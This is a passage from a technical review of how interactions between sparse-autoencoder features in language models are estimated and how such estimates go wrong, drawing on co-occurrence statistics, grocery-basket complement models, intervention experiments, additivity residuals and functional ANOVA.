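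A similar problem arises in a dictionary when a pair of features looks important because one of them co-varies with a third. If "doctor" interacts with "prescription", and "physician" tends to rise and fall in strength with "doctor", a test of "physician" and "prescription" alone will also show an interaction. Testing 134 million pairs one by one risks this error for every pair, so the researcher should re-estimate the strongest candidates together.

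### How these errors could arise with dictionary features

Recording only whether features are active, and not how strongly, can create a false interaction even when all effects are linear. Suppose each unit of star's strength raises a score by 1 and coffee has no effect, but star's average strength is 3 when coffee is present and 2 when it is absent. The average score is then 0 with neither feature, 2 with star alone, 0 with coffee alone and 3 with both. This gives a false interaction of 1, which disappears when the researcher uses the actual strengths.

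But with actual strengths, curvature can look like an interaction. If the effect of star levels off at high strengths, and star and coffee tend to be strong on the same tokens, the product gets a spurious negative weight. The network may also contain a unit that levels off in the sum of star and coffee, which would be a real interaction. In that case coffee alone can bring the response closer to its limit, but this is hard to tell from tokens on which both strengths rise together. The model should therefore include a squared term or, better, a flexible curve for each feature before anyone interprets the products.

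The "Starbucks" example is an even closer parallel to the gene case. Suppose the network has a brand feature that simply adds its direction to the activation vector, but the dictionary lacks that feature. The brand is much more common on tokens with both star and coffee than on tokens with only one. An interaction term for the pair would therefore capture the missing feature, just as the two measured variants captured the third, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network builds the brand from star and coffee.

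Interpretability researchers can look for a missing feature more easily than the geneticists could, because they have the complete activation vector. They could train a larger dictionary and see whether the interaction disappears when one of its features is added to the model. The result would be harder to interpret than in genetics, because a larger SAE can create a "Starbucks" entry even if the network builds the brand from its parts, whereas a genetic variant exists whether or not anyone has sequenced it. A single entry and a combination of parts can fit the activations equally well, so a researcher has to look at how earlier layers produce the brand direction to choose between them.

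A dictionary can also contain a feature but fail to activate it when its concept is present. This happens in feature absorption, where a specific feature also represents a more general one. An "animal" feature may be inactive on most tokens about dogs because the "dog" feature's direction already includes the animal part. Leaving the animal feature inactive keeps the code sparse. Suppose the animal concept raises some score by 1 and the dog concept raises it by another 2. The score is then 3 on dog tokens, whether the dog feature is active alone or with the animal feature. It is 1 when only the animal feature is active and 0 when neither is, so the contrast is 3 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −1. The two concepts' effects are additive in the network, and the interaction comes only from the overlap between the two dictionary features. When looking for spurious negative interactions, the first pairs to check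 are those in which one feature is a special case of the other.

The choice of scale matters whenever the outcome is a prediction. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each word and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax. If two features change only one word's logit, that logit equals the word's log-odds plus a constant. Effects that add in logits will therefore falsely appear to interact when a researcher measures probabilities, as in the table above. Reporting the interaction in both logits and probabilities would at least show whether its sign depends on the scale.

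Activation vectors have a natural scale because the network's layers add their outputs to the vector. Some researchers rescale each vector to a fixed length before training a dictionary, which can create interactions. Suppose star and coffee each add a vector of length 1, perpendicular to each other and to a baseline of length 1. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the star component is 0.71 when star occurs alone and 0.58 when coffee is also present, an interaction of −0.13. Rescaling all vectors by the same constant avoids this.

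### Squared terms in PolySAE

PolySAE's quadratic term may turn the curvature of single features into interactions, because it keeps the squares that a factorization machine subtracts. Writing $u_i$ for the entries of feature $i$'s embedding that the quadratic term uses, the term expands to

$$\lambda_2\,C^{(2)}\Big[\sum_i z_i^2\,(u_i\odot u_i)+2\sum_{i<j}z_iz_j\,(u_i\odot u_j)\Big]$$

The first sum describes how a single feature's contribution curves as its strength grows, and the second describes interactions. Both use the same embeddings, so training cannot adjust one without affecting the other.

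Take one coordinate, in which star has the entry 1 and coffee the entry 0.1. The decoder computes

$$(z_{\text{star}}+0.1\,z_{\text{coffee}})^2=z_{\text{star}}^2+0.2\,z_{\text{star}}z_{\text{coffee}}+0.01\,z_{\text{coffee}}^2$$

Even if training learned this coordinate only because star's contribution is curved, the pair still gets a weight of 0.2, 20 times the weight on coffee's own squared term. The pair's weight would be zero only if coffee had an entry of zero in every coordinate that star uses, or if the products of their entries cancelled across coordinates.

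With 16,384 features and 64 coordinates in GPT-2 Small, there is little room for either. Even if every feature used only one coordinate and they were spread evenly, each coordinate would have 256 features, and 2.1 million pairs of features would share a coordinate. If every feature had a curved contribution, all of those pairs would have weights that correspond to no interaction in the network.

An SAE's own encoder could supply the curvature. Suppose the encoder subtracts an offset of 1 from a concept's true size, so sizes of 2 and 4 become strengths of 1 and 3, and the strength is zero when the concept is absent. No straight line through zero turns 1 into 2 and 3 into 4. But a line plus a square does, since

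$$\tfrac73 z-\tfrac13 z^2$$

gives exactly 2 and 4. A squared term therefore lowers the reconstruction error even though the concept's contribution to the activation vector is perfectly linear.

Training works against false pair weights because they raise the error on tokens where both features are active. False weights should therefore be most common among pairs that rarely co-activate, since these pairs have little influence on training. This fits with the weak correlation between interaction strength and co-activation in PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues take as a sign of real composition.

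All of this is derived from the published formulas, not from experiments. It shows that PolySAE can produce false pairs, but not that it does so often enough to matter. The effect could be negligible if trained encoders have small offsets or if the squares contribute little.

Subtracting the squares, as a factorization machine does, would only partly solve the problem, because the decoder would then have products but no squares. As in the regression at the start of this section, the products could approximate the missing squared terms. A better design would subtract the squares from the interaction term and add a separate term $c_i z_i^2 d_i$ for each feature, with its own weight $c_i$. This would add 16,384 parameters for GPT-2 Small, about 2 percent of the number PolySAE already adds.

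The first test should use artificial activations built from known features, with some curved contributions and no interactions, so that any pair weight PolySAE learns is spurious. Researchers could then train the version with separate squares on real activations and compare its strongest pairs with those of the original. They would need to train each version several times, because pair weights may also vary between runs. Pairs that are strong in most runs of the original but weak in most runs with separate squares would probably be caused by curvature.

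## Co-occurrence and interaction

In a two-by-two table for two features, the number of tokens in each cell shows how often the features co-activate, and the average outcomes across the cells show whether they interact. Neither determines the other. Features for indentation and semicolons may co-activate on thousands of lines of code while their effects just add. "Kick" and "bucket" rarely occur together, but when they do, the meaning often has nothing to do with either word. Small counts make estimates of an interaction less precise.

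### Complements and shared tastes

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if it reduces that demand. Products can sell together without being complements. Parents often buy baby formula and diapers on the same trip, but if the store runs out of formula, they still need diapers. Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017) use this example in *SHOPPER*, and their model of the same name is designed to distinguish such pairs from complements.

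In SHOPPER, a customer fills a basket one item at a time. Apart from random noise, the value of item $c$ to customer $u$ in week $w$ is

$$\lambda_c+\theta_u^\top\alpha_c-\gamma_u^\top\beta_c\log r_c+\delta_w^\top\mu_c+\rho_c^\top\bar\alpha$$

The terms stand for the item's general popularity, the customer's tastes, the customer's sensitivity to the price $r_c$, the season, and the interaction with the basket. The vector $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the embeddings $\alpha$ of the items already chosen. All terms except popularity are low-rank factorizations. Each item has one vector for its role as a candidate ($\rho_c$) and another for its role in the basket ($\alpha_c$). This allows two similar products to have a negative interaction, which is difficult to represent with an ordinary factorization machine.

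The taste term is the same on all of a customer's trips, while the interaction term changes with the basket. If parents buy diapers equally often with and without formula, their tastes explain the purchases and the interaction can stay near zero. Similarly, the season term can explain why products such as Halloween candy and pumpkin cookies sell in the same weeks, without an interaction between them.

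### What price changes add

Ruiz and colleagues illustrate the role of prices with simulated customers. New parents buy coffee with probability 0.95 when it is cheap and 0.1 when it is expensive. They decide separately whether to buy diapers, with the same probabilities. College students buy neither. Each price is high 40 percent of the time. Coffee and diapers each appear in 30.5 percent of all baskets, and both appear together in 18.6 percent, twice the 9.3 percent expected if the purchases were independent. Yet raising the price of coffee has no effect on diaper sales.

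The simulated customers always buy both taco shells and taco seasoning or neither, so a higher price for the shells also reduces sales of the seasoning. To capture this, SHOPPER needs an extra step called thinking ahead, which adds the value of the best next item to the value of the current one. When taco shells were expensive, thinking ahead lowered the model's predicted chance that a new parent would pick up the seasoning first from 17 percent to 6 percent. On test trips with more high prices, it raised the average log probability of the purchases from −2.79 to −2.26.

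A price change works like a small experiment on one product if it is unrelated to demand for the other. But stores do not set prices at random, and they may discount candy just before Halloween, when people would buy more of it anyway. SHOPPER's season term is meant to remove this kind of bias, but it corrects only for what the calendar week captures.

### SHOPPER on grocery data

Ruiz and colleagues fitted the model to 570,878 baskets that 3,206 customers bought at a large grocery store over 97 weeks. They first grouped the products into 374 categories and compared SHOPPER with models that include only some of its terms. The table gives the average log probability each model assigned to a purchase in the last two months, where higher is better.

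| Model | All purchases | Price at least 15% from the month's average |
|---|---|---|
| Item pairs only (Bernoulli embeddings) | −5.119 | −5.250 |
| Tastes only (Poisson factorization) | −4.914 | −5.061 |
| SHOPPER, tastes and item pairs | −4.744 | −4.82 |
| SHOPPER, all terms | −4.724 | −4.64 |

Adding prices and seasons to SHOPPER improves its score by only 0.02 on all purchases but by 0.18 when prices are unusual. This is good evidence that SHOPPER predicts how a product's sales respond to its own price. The comparison does not test the harder claim that the price of hot dogs affects sales of buns.

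The evidence for complements is a list of product pairs from a second fit, which covered 5,590 individual products. A soft tortilla's strongest partners are three brands of taco seasoning, and hot dog buns pair most strongly with three kinds of frankfurter. These pairs make sense, but Ruiz and colleagues left thinking ahead out of this fit to save computation, even though their simulation relied on it to separate complements from shared tastes.

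One of SHOPPER's results seems to reflect co-occurrence rather than interaction. Mustard's second-strongest partner, after hot dog buns, is a pack of forks. Forks hardly make mustard more useful, so people probably buy both for a cookout. SHOPPER has terms for the customer and the week but none for the purpose of the trip, which Ruiz and colleagues mention as a possible extension. The topic of a document can similarly make dictionary features occur together. Comparing tokens within the same document would remove some of the topic's influence.

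### Substitutes rarely share a basket

Two brands of taco shells interact strongly, since buying one removes the need for the other. Such pairs are hard to find by looking for products that never sell together, because the average product is in only 0.19 percent of the baskets. If customers chose two such products independently, the products would share about two baskets on average in the whole dataset, and about 14 percent of such pairs would share none.

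Ruiz and colleagues therefore compare what goes with each product. For each of two products, they compute the probability of every other product coming next when the basket contains only that product. If the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, the products are "exchangeable". Different kinds of tortilla are highly exchangeable, for example. Hot dogs and buns can look exchangeable too, because both go with ketchup. A likely pair of substitutes must therefore also have a low complementarity score.

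The same comparison could find near-duplicate features in a dictionary, such as "doctor" and "physician", even if the sparsity limit usually leaves only one of them active.

### Overlap weighted by use

Costa and Tolooshams bring co-occurrence into the geometry of a dictionary. Their effective interference, the average cross term in the squared length of a reconstruction, has three factors:

$$I_{ij}=(d_i^\top d_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

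The effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ is the overlap of their directions multiplied by $\pi_{ij}$, the share of tokens on which both are active, and by $M_{ij}$, the average product of their strengths on those tokens. With an overlap of 0.1, the effective interference is 0.001 both for a pair that co-activates on 1 percent of tokens with an average product of 1 and for a pair that co-activates on 0.01 percent of tokens with an average product of 100. If two features never co-activate, their effective interference is zero even if their directions are identical.

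The experiments used four types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 16,384 features, 40 of them active per token. During training, the total squared overlap between directions increased, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. A researcher who measured only the angles between directions would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

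The explanation is that training mainly separates directions whose features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams prove this for a simple SAE without offsets, in which each feature's encoder and decoder use the same vector of length 1. If exactly two features are active on a token, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes their squared overlap by about

$$-4\eta\,(d_i^\top d_j)^2\,\|z_id_i-z_jd_j\|^2$$

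which is never positive. Pairs that never co-activate don't get this push. The proof covers one step with two active features, but the experiments show the same tendency with 40.

The result was different in SAEs with separate encoder and decoder vectors, which are most of the SAEs in use. Features that often co-activated strongly tended to keep overlapping decoder directions. But each feature's encoder vector was nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction, so one feature's contribution to the activation hardly raised the other's strength. The absolute values of the cross terms added up to 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's average squared length. After positive and negative terms cancelled, 15 to 25 percent remained.

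Since the same activations produce different amounts of interference in different SAEs, the measure describes the dictionary at least as much as the language model. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that it does not capture interactions among the true concepts and does not imply causal relevance. It also doesn't distinguish co-occurrence from interaction, as in the formula-and-diapers example. Two features with overlapping directions that are both common in biology texts will have high effective interference whether or not the network combines them.

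### Connections that never matter

Co-activation is also a problem in circuit tracing, where researchers work out which features activate which others. Suppose an early feature adds $z_i d_i$ to the activation vector and a later feature's encoder multiplies that vector by $e_j$. The early feature then adds $z_i\,e_j^\top d_i$ to the later one's encoder sum. The fixed factor, $V_{ij}=e_j^\top d_i$, is called a virtual weight. It describes the effect of one feature on another, so it is not an interaction weight, but it can likewise be large for two features that are never active together.

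When a model has many more features than dimensions, most virtual weights cannot be zero. Interference weights are those that have no relevant effect or make predictions worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a clear case in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", this model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight worsens every prediction it affects, but it does little damage because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

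Turner and colleagues wrote out all direct connections among the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those through attention, which gave 331 million weights. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the predictions. Removing the 70 percent with the smallest effect raised the loss by 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Removing the numerically smallest weights instead did much more damage.

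Large weights can be meaningful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they favored plausible Chinese characters. But a one-layer model would still be hard to read after removing interference. Nearly half of a random sample of weights reduced the loss on average, so well over 100 million weights would remain.

### Reweighting by co-activation

Measuring the effect of every weight takes too much computation for a large model. The same group at Anthropic had earlier introduced a simpler correction, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

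$$\text{TWERA}_{ij}=V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

The fraction is the average strength of the source feature $i$ across tokens, with each token weighted by the strength of the target feature $j$. Its numerator is the average product that also appears in effective interference. A virtual weight of 5 between features that never co-activate becomes 0, while a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.8 if the fraction is 4.

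The fraction depends on the text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that TWERA values often differ a lot from the raw weights, which makes them sensitive to the dataset. Suppose a "Python" feature is connected to a "snake" feature. If the fraction is 2 in zoology texts and 0.2 in programming forums, TWERA is ten times as large for the zoology texts, although the network is the same.

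TWERA can also miss real connections. When a feature with a strong negative weight to another is active, it may keep the other inactive. The two then never co-activate, just as two competing brands of taco shells rarely share a basket, so TWERA is zero. Co-activation data alone can't distinguish this suppression from an interference weight. A researcher would have to remove the first feature and check whether the second becomes active.

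Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid co-activation statistics. Their method, WeightLens, keeps only unusually large weights, then runs the corresponding tokens through the model to check that they activate the feature. This works for features that respond to particular tokens, but not for those that depend on context. It also cannot check the tokens a feature promotes in the output, so it could not have checked the "utions" weight, which was an output weight.

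### The correlation of 0.06

To get the weak correlation that they read as a sign of composition in PolySAE, Koromilas and colleagues compared two quantities for each pair in the GPT-2 Small dictionary. They computed the length of the quadratic interaction direction,

$$B_{ij}=\lambda_2\,\big\|C^{(2)}(u_i\odot u_j)\big\|$$

and counted the tokens in one million web texts on which both features were active. The correlation between the two was 0.06. For comparison, they took a plain SAE and correlated the covariance of two features' strengths with the same kind of count, which gave 0.82.

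The 0.06 does rule out one disappointing possibility, that the interaction weights are little more than a table of co-activation counts. But the contrast with 0.82 means much less than it seems to, because $B_{ij}$ comes from the decoder's weights and the covariance comes from data. For features that are usually inactive, covariance is almost the same thing as co-activation. In the notation above,

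$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\pi_{ij}M_{ij}-\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$$

If two features are each active on 0.4 percent of tokens, always with strength 1, and co-activate on 0.1 percent, their covariance is 0.001 − 0.000016 = 0.000984, which is nearly the co-activation rate itself. A high correlation between covariance and co-activation counts is therefore close to guaranteed, and PolySAE's own codes would probably show it too. A fairer comparison would use weights for both models, for example by correlating the overlap between a plain SAE's decoder directions with the counts.

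We would also expect a correlation near zero between $B_{ij}$ and the co-activation counts if the decoder's embeddings were random, because it would have no information about which features co-activate. The training data do not constrain PolySAE's weights for pairs that never co-activated. If there are many such pairs, they can pull the correlation toward zero regardless of what the decoder has learned about other pairs.

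Real composition may not produce a low correlation. People buy taco shells and seasoning together because they are complements, and writers often put words together because the combination means something. Some true interactions should therefore be between features that often co-activate.

### A test with realized weights

A better test would start from how much each interaction contributes on real text. Since feature strengths are never negative, the average length of the vector that a pair's quadratic term adds to the reconstruction is

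$$R_{ij}=2\,|\lambda_2|\,\big\|C^{(2)}(u_i\odot u_j)\big\|\;\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$$

Like effective interference and TWERA, this measure multiplies a fixed weight by the average product of strengths. It is zero for pairs that never co-activate and correlates with co-activation by construction, so that correlation is no longer informative. The useful comparison is between $R$ and what a decoder without learned interactions would give.

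One baseline is a shuffled decoder, in which each feature gets the interaction embedding of another feature of similar frequency. Another is a decoder whose interaction parameters keep their random starting values, rescaled to match the trained decoder's average weight. Both should use the trained model's codes, so that only the weights differ. Random baselines matter because SAEs with largely random parts have scored nearly as well as trained ones on sparse probing.

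The published 0.06 cannot replace this comparison. Let $w$ be the weights and $c$ the average products of strengths, and let $s_w$ and $s_c$ be their standard deviations divided by their means. Over all pairs, the average of $wc$ is

$$\bar w\,\bar c\,(1+r\,s_w s_c)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $w$ and $c$. A full shuffle brings $r$ close to zero. Suppose $r$ is 0.06 and $s_w$ is 1. If $s_c$ is 2, the trained decoder's average is only 12 percent higher than the shuffled one's. If $s_c$ is 30, because a few pairs co-activate far more than the rest, it is 180 percent higher. The same small correlation could thus mean that training has hardly matched the weights to the pairs in use, or that it has matched them quite well.

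A high $R$ would still not show that the interaction direction is right, but data from Koromilas and colleagues could help test it. For each of 27 compounds, they averaged the activations from 20 sentences with the concept, subtracted the average from 20 sentences without it, and compared the result with the sum of the two features' linear directions. They could subtract the part that the linear directions explain and check whether the interaction direction matches the rest better than other pairs' interaction directions do.

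The last step is an intervention on the language model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* tests only single features, but its controls can be adapted to pairs. It uses the weights to predict which output token a feature promotes, then removes the feature and measures how much that token's score changes. As a control, it removes another feature from the same layer that has a matched norm and is active on the same token, but has no clear link to particular output tokens. Removing the tested feature had a larger effect than removing the control in 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and layer. For a PolySAE pair, the researcher would subtract only $2\lambda_2z_iz_j\,C^{(2)}(u_i\odot u_j)$ from the activation vector, leaving both linear directions in place. The control would be to subtract another pair's interaction vector, of equal length and active on the same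 token.

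## Measuring interactions by intervention

Many of the errors described so far arise because nobody chose which variables would occur together. An econometrician cannot assign years of schooling at random, and a store does not control which products its customers buy together. But an interpretability researcher can take a token on which star and coffee are both active and subtract star's contribution, coffee's contribution, or both from the activation vector. Running the remaining layers on these three versions and the unedited one fills all four cells of the two-by-two table. This is a full factorial experiment, meaning one that tests every combination.

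This design rules out several kinds of false interaction. The text, the other features and the reconstruction error stay the same in all four cells, so a brand feature missing from the dictionary cannot make star and coffee appear to interact. The researcher switches the two features independently, so a curved effect of one cannot be mistaken for an interaction between them. Because the network gives the same output every time, four runs determine the contrast for that token exactly. Claflin's test of formality and emotion did not fully follow this design, because it changed the strength of only one feature.

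The contrast measures how later layers respond to the two features. To find out whether earlier layers built the brand direction from star and coffee, the researcher would have to remove both features at an earlier layer and measure the brand direction at a later one.

### Why recorded text is not enough

Interpretability researchers often choose features by how well their strengths correlate with a behavior, then use those features to change the behavior. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that this correlation generally does not determine the effect of intervening on a feature. Recorded activations show the network's response only along the directions in which those activations vary. If an intervention moves the activation vector in another direction, two networks can agree on every recorded activation and still respond in opposite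 ways.

The experiments used four combinations of a language model and an SAE. When single features were removed, the model's gradient (the slope of its output with respect to the activation) correctly predicted the sign of the change in output in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's strength did so in only 17 to 35 percent. One likely reason is that the regression used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

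Measuring the interaction between two features requires data from all four combinations of active and inactive. If the features never co-activate in recorded text, the combination with both active is missing, and an interaction of any size fits the data.

### SAE Additivity Residuals

With 16 features, a full factorial design needs $2^{16}$ = 65,536 runs for every prompt. Ma and colleagues run a random sample of 384 instead. They take the 16 strongest features on a token and keep each one with probability one half. If $S$ is the set of features they keep, the edited activation is

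$$\tilde h(S)=h-\sum_{i\notin S}z_i d_i$$

and $g(S)$ is the behavior that follows, such as the difference between the scores for "is" and "are". They then fit models of increasing order to $g$. The first-order model has a constant and 16 separate effects. The pairwise model adds 120 interactions, for 137 coefficients in total. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the variation that the best model of order $r$ leaves unexplained:

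$$\mathrm{SAR}_r=\frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S)-a_r(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_S[g(S)]}$$

where $a_r$ is that model. As an example, suppose that the invented "latte" scores come from keeping or removing star and coffee on one token:

| Features kept | Score | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | −0.125 | 1.125 |
| Star | 1.5 | 2.625 | −1.125 |
| Coffee | 4.0 | 5.125 | −1.125 |
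| Both | 9.0 | 7.875 | 1.125 |

The average squared error is 1.27 and the variance of the scores is 10.05, so $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 0.126. A pairwise model fits all four scores exactly, so $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is zero. The interaction of 4.5 makes up half of the score when both features are present, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the variance. The residual can therefore be small even when an interaction matters a lot for one combination of features.

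When there are more features, the contrast for a pair depends on which of the others are present. Under this sampling scheme, the pairwise part of the residual uses each pair's average contrast:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1-\mathrm{SAR}_2=\frac{1}{16\,\mathrm{Var}[g]}\sum_{i<j}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{ij}]\big)^2$$

In the example, $4.5^2/16 = 1.27$, as in the table. If a pair's contrast is positive when a third feature is present and equally negative when it is absent, the contrast averages to zero and the effect counts as a third-order interaction.

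### Results for 18 combinations

The main experiments covered six behaviors, including subject-verb agreement, pronoun choice and factual recall, in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B). Median first-order residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up separate effects explained 92 to 98 percent of the variation. These figures come from fairly late layers, where features have less opportunity to interact because fewer layers remain. At layer 8 of Llama, the residual for comparing numbers was 0.32.

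Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The rank correlation between predicted and measured behavior on held-out subsets, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. They also used each model to pick the highest-scoring subset. The additive model's choice fell short of the best by 2.7 percent of the range of scores, and the pairwise model's choice by 0.5 percent.

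To test whether SAE features are better units than arbitrary ones, they divided the same total contribution into 16 random mixtures of the original 16 features, spanning the same subspace. The SAE features had a lower first-order residual in every combination. In Mistral, the residuals were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures on subject-verb agreement, and 0.065 and 0.066 on comparing numbers.

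Part of this advantage may come from SAE features concentrating an effect in fewer pieces. Suppose the behavior depends only on star, but nonlinearly. Keeping or removing star as a whole gives two values and no interaction. If star's contribution is spread over 16 mixtures, the effect of removing one depends on how many others remain, so the same nonlinearity appears as interactions. Concentrating effects is still useful in a dictionary, but features can do this without each matching one of the network's own units.

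Another control replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 third-order terms drawn at random from the 560 possible ones. The pairwise model ordered subsets better in all 18 combinations, but the control was weak. Its random terms mostly fitted noise, and it also ordered subsets worse than the plain additive model in every combination. The comparison also cannot show how much third-order interactions matter as a whole, because each draw included only 21 percent of the possible triples.

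### Predicting the effect of combined steering

In the steering test, Ma and colleagues added up to 16 published feature directions to Llama, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. They tried 1,024 combinations of directions and used half of them to fit the models. Adding pairwise terms to the models raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained share from 0.64 to 0.39.

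Effects are much less additive here than in the earlier experiments. Adding a direction can push activations further than removing one, and a direction added at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a small change in scores can turn a wrong answer into a right one or leave the answer unchanged.

The improvement was uneven across the 14 subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law, and it fell slightly for economics, engineering and math. The average result is therefore better as evidence that steering directions interact than as a guide to steering on a particular subject.

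### Why reconstruction error does not predict additivity

Ma and colleagues also compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. How often the additive model got the direction of a change wrong had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the first-order residual, and of −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error.

An SAE with a large reconstruction error can still have features whose effects add up. The edited vector equals the original activation minus the removed contributions, so it always includes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that part is the same for every subset of features. The residual depends on how the later layers respond along the directions of the chosen features.

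The comparison is somewhat biased toward the additivity residual, because the residual comes from the same fitted model and the same held-out subsets as the mistakes it is supposed to predict.

### Fitting 137 coefficients to 256 subsets

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues fit the pairwise model to 256 subsets and test it on the other 128. The measured second-order residual was 21 percent higher with 224 fitting subsets than with 256. Because it was still changing, they do not treat it as a precise estimate.

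Most of this change seems to be ordinary fitting error. When a regression estimates $p$ coefficients from $n$ cases, its expected error on new cases is roughly $(n-1)/(n-p-1)$ times that of the best possible model. Dividing the reported residuals by this factor gives nearly the same number each time:

| Fitting subsets | Reported residual | Factor for 137 coefficients | Residual after division |
|---|---|---|---|
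| 160 | 0.0307 | 7.23 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.54 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.59 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.16 | 0.0042 |

The true residual is therefore probably less than half the reported one, so the published figures understate how much pairs explain. The same correction matters for steering, where the factor with 512 fitting subsets is 1.37 for the pairwise model and 1.03 for the additive one. Pairs have to explain about a quarter of the additive model's residual before the held-out error improves, so the five subjects with a higher residual under the pairwise model may still have real pairwise interactions.

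The ranking of the subsets is more reliable than the size of the residual. When Ma and colleagues drew five new sets of subsets for the same prompts, the first-order residual typically varied by 14 percent and rank fidelity by 0.4 percent.

### Activations the model never produces

Removing about half of a token's 16 strongest features creates a vector that ordinary text may never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ centered at the origin, the points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle.

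Such a vector does no harm if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which natural inputs never use. This is a particular risk for interactions because if a hidden pathway responds in only one of the four cells, the contrast will include its effect, even though the model never combines the two features that way on real text.

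Distance from natural activations does not reliably identify misleading interventions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions succeeded through them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. On a pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, distance to the nearest natural activation identified these interventions with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.38, averaged within each kind of pathway. Chance is 0.5, so the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

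Their alternative restricts later neurons to the range of values they take on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range (AUC 0.82 to 1.00), but did not work reliably when only the combination of their values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, compared with about 30 percent in one setup with Qwen2.5-7B.

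Milder edits are also a useful check. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine combinations. One would expect this drop from any smooth curve, so it does not show that the larger edits used hidden pathways. But it does mean that an interaction measured by removing features completely may be larger than the one that matters for small changes.

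### The baseline determines the main effects

In the "latte" table, star's main effect is 0.5 if coffee is absent and 5.0 if it is present. Experiments that remove features start with coffee present, so they measure 5.0, while the usual regression formula starts with coffee absent and gives 0.5. The effect can also be averaged over both cases. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines a main effect as an average that depends on the weights given to the other factors.

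Functional ANOVA makes the weights explicit. It divides a function into a constant, main effects and interactions, and requires every interaction to average to zero over each of its variables. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call such an interaction pure, meaning it is variation that no smaller set of variables can explain.

Their algorithm starts from any table of interactions and moves the row and column averages into the main effects. The product term for star and coffee is 4.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the average of the star row is 2.25. Moving it into star's main effect leaves −2.25 and 2.25 in that row. The column averages are now −1.125 and 1.125, and moving them into coffee's main effect leaves

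$$\begin{pmatrix}1.125&-1.125\\-1.125&1.125\end{pmatrix}$$

These are the errors of the additive fit above. The model's predictions have not changed, but star's main effect has grown from 0.5 to 2.75. With unequal weights, the algorithm may have to repeat the two steps several times.

The weights can matter a great deal. The table assumes that star and coffee are independent and equally common:

| How often each feature is present | Star's main effect | Coffee's main effect | Variation due to the interaction |
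|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.52 | 3.02 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.75 | 5.25 | 12.6% |
| 90% | 4.55 | 7.05 | 2.5% |

The two-by-two contrast is 4.5 in every row, and only how the variation is divided changes. An additivity residual measured with half the features removed therefore doesn't estimate how much interactions matter in ordinary text. SPEX's Fourier coefficients use the same equal weights and have the same limitation.

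Lengerich and colleagues show that an arbitrary split can mislead. In a model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, an error that purification removed. In a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, the sign of some main effects depended on the weights.

Purification also shows that logical AND and logical OR contain interactions of equal size and opposite sign. A pure interaction alone is therefore not enough to tell whether two features form a conjunction. The simplest remedy is to report the average outcome in each of the four cells, so that readers can compute whichever split they need. Researchers still have to choose a scale with either method.

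### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A search over many pairs also needs a limit on false findings. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Diamond, a method for controlling this rate for interactions, in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*.

Diamond adds a knockoff for every variable. A knockoff is an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables as the original but contains no extra information about the outcome. Diamond trains a model on the originals and knockoffs and scores every pair. A pair that includes a knockoff cannot be a real interaction, so the number of such pairs with high scores indicates how many of the other high scores are false.

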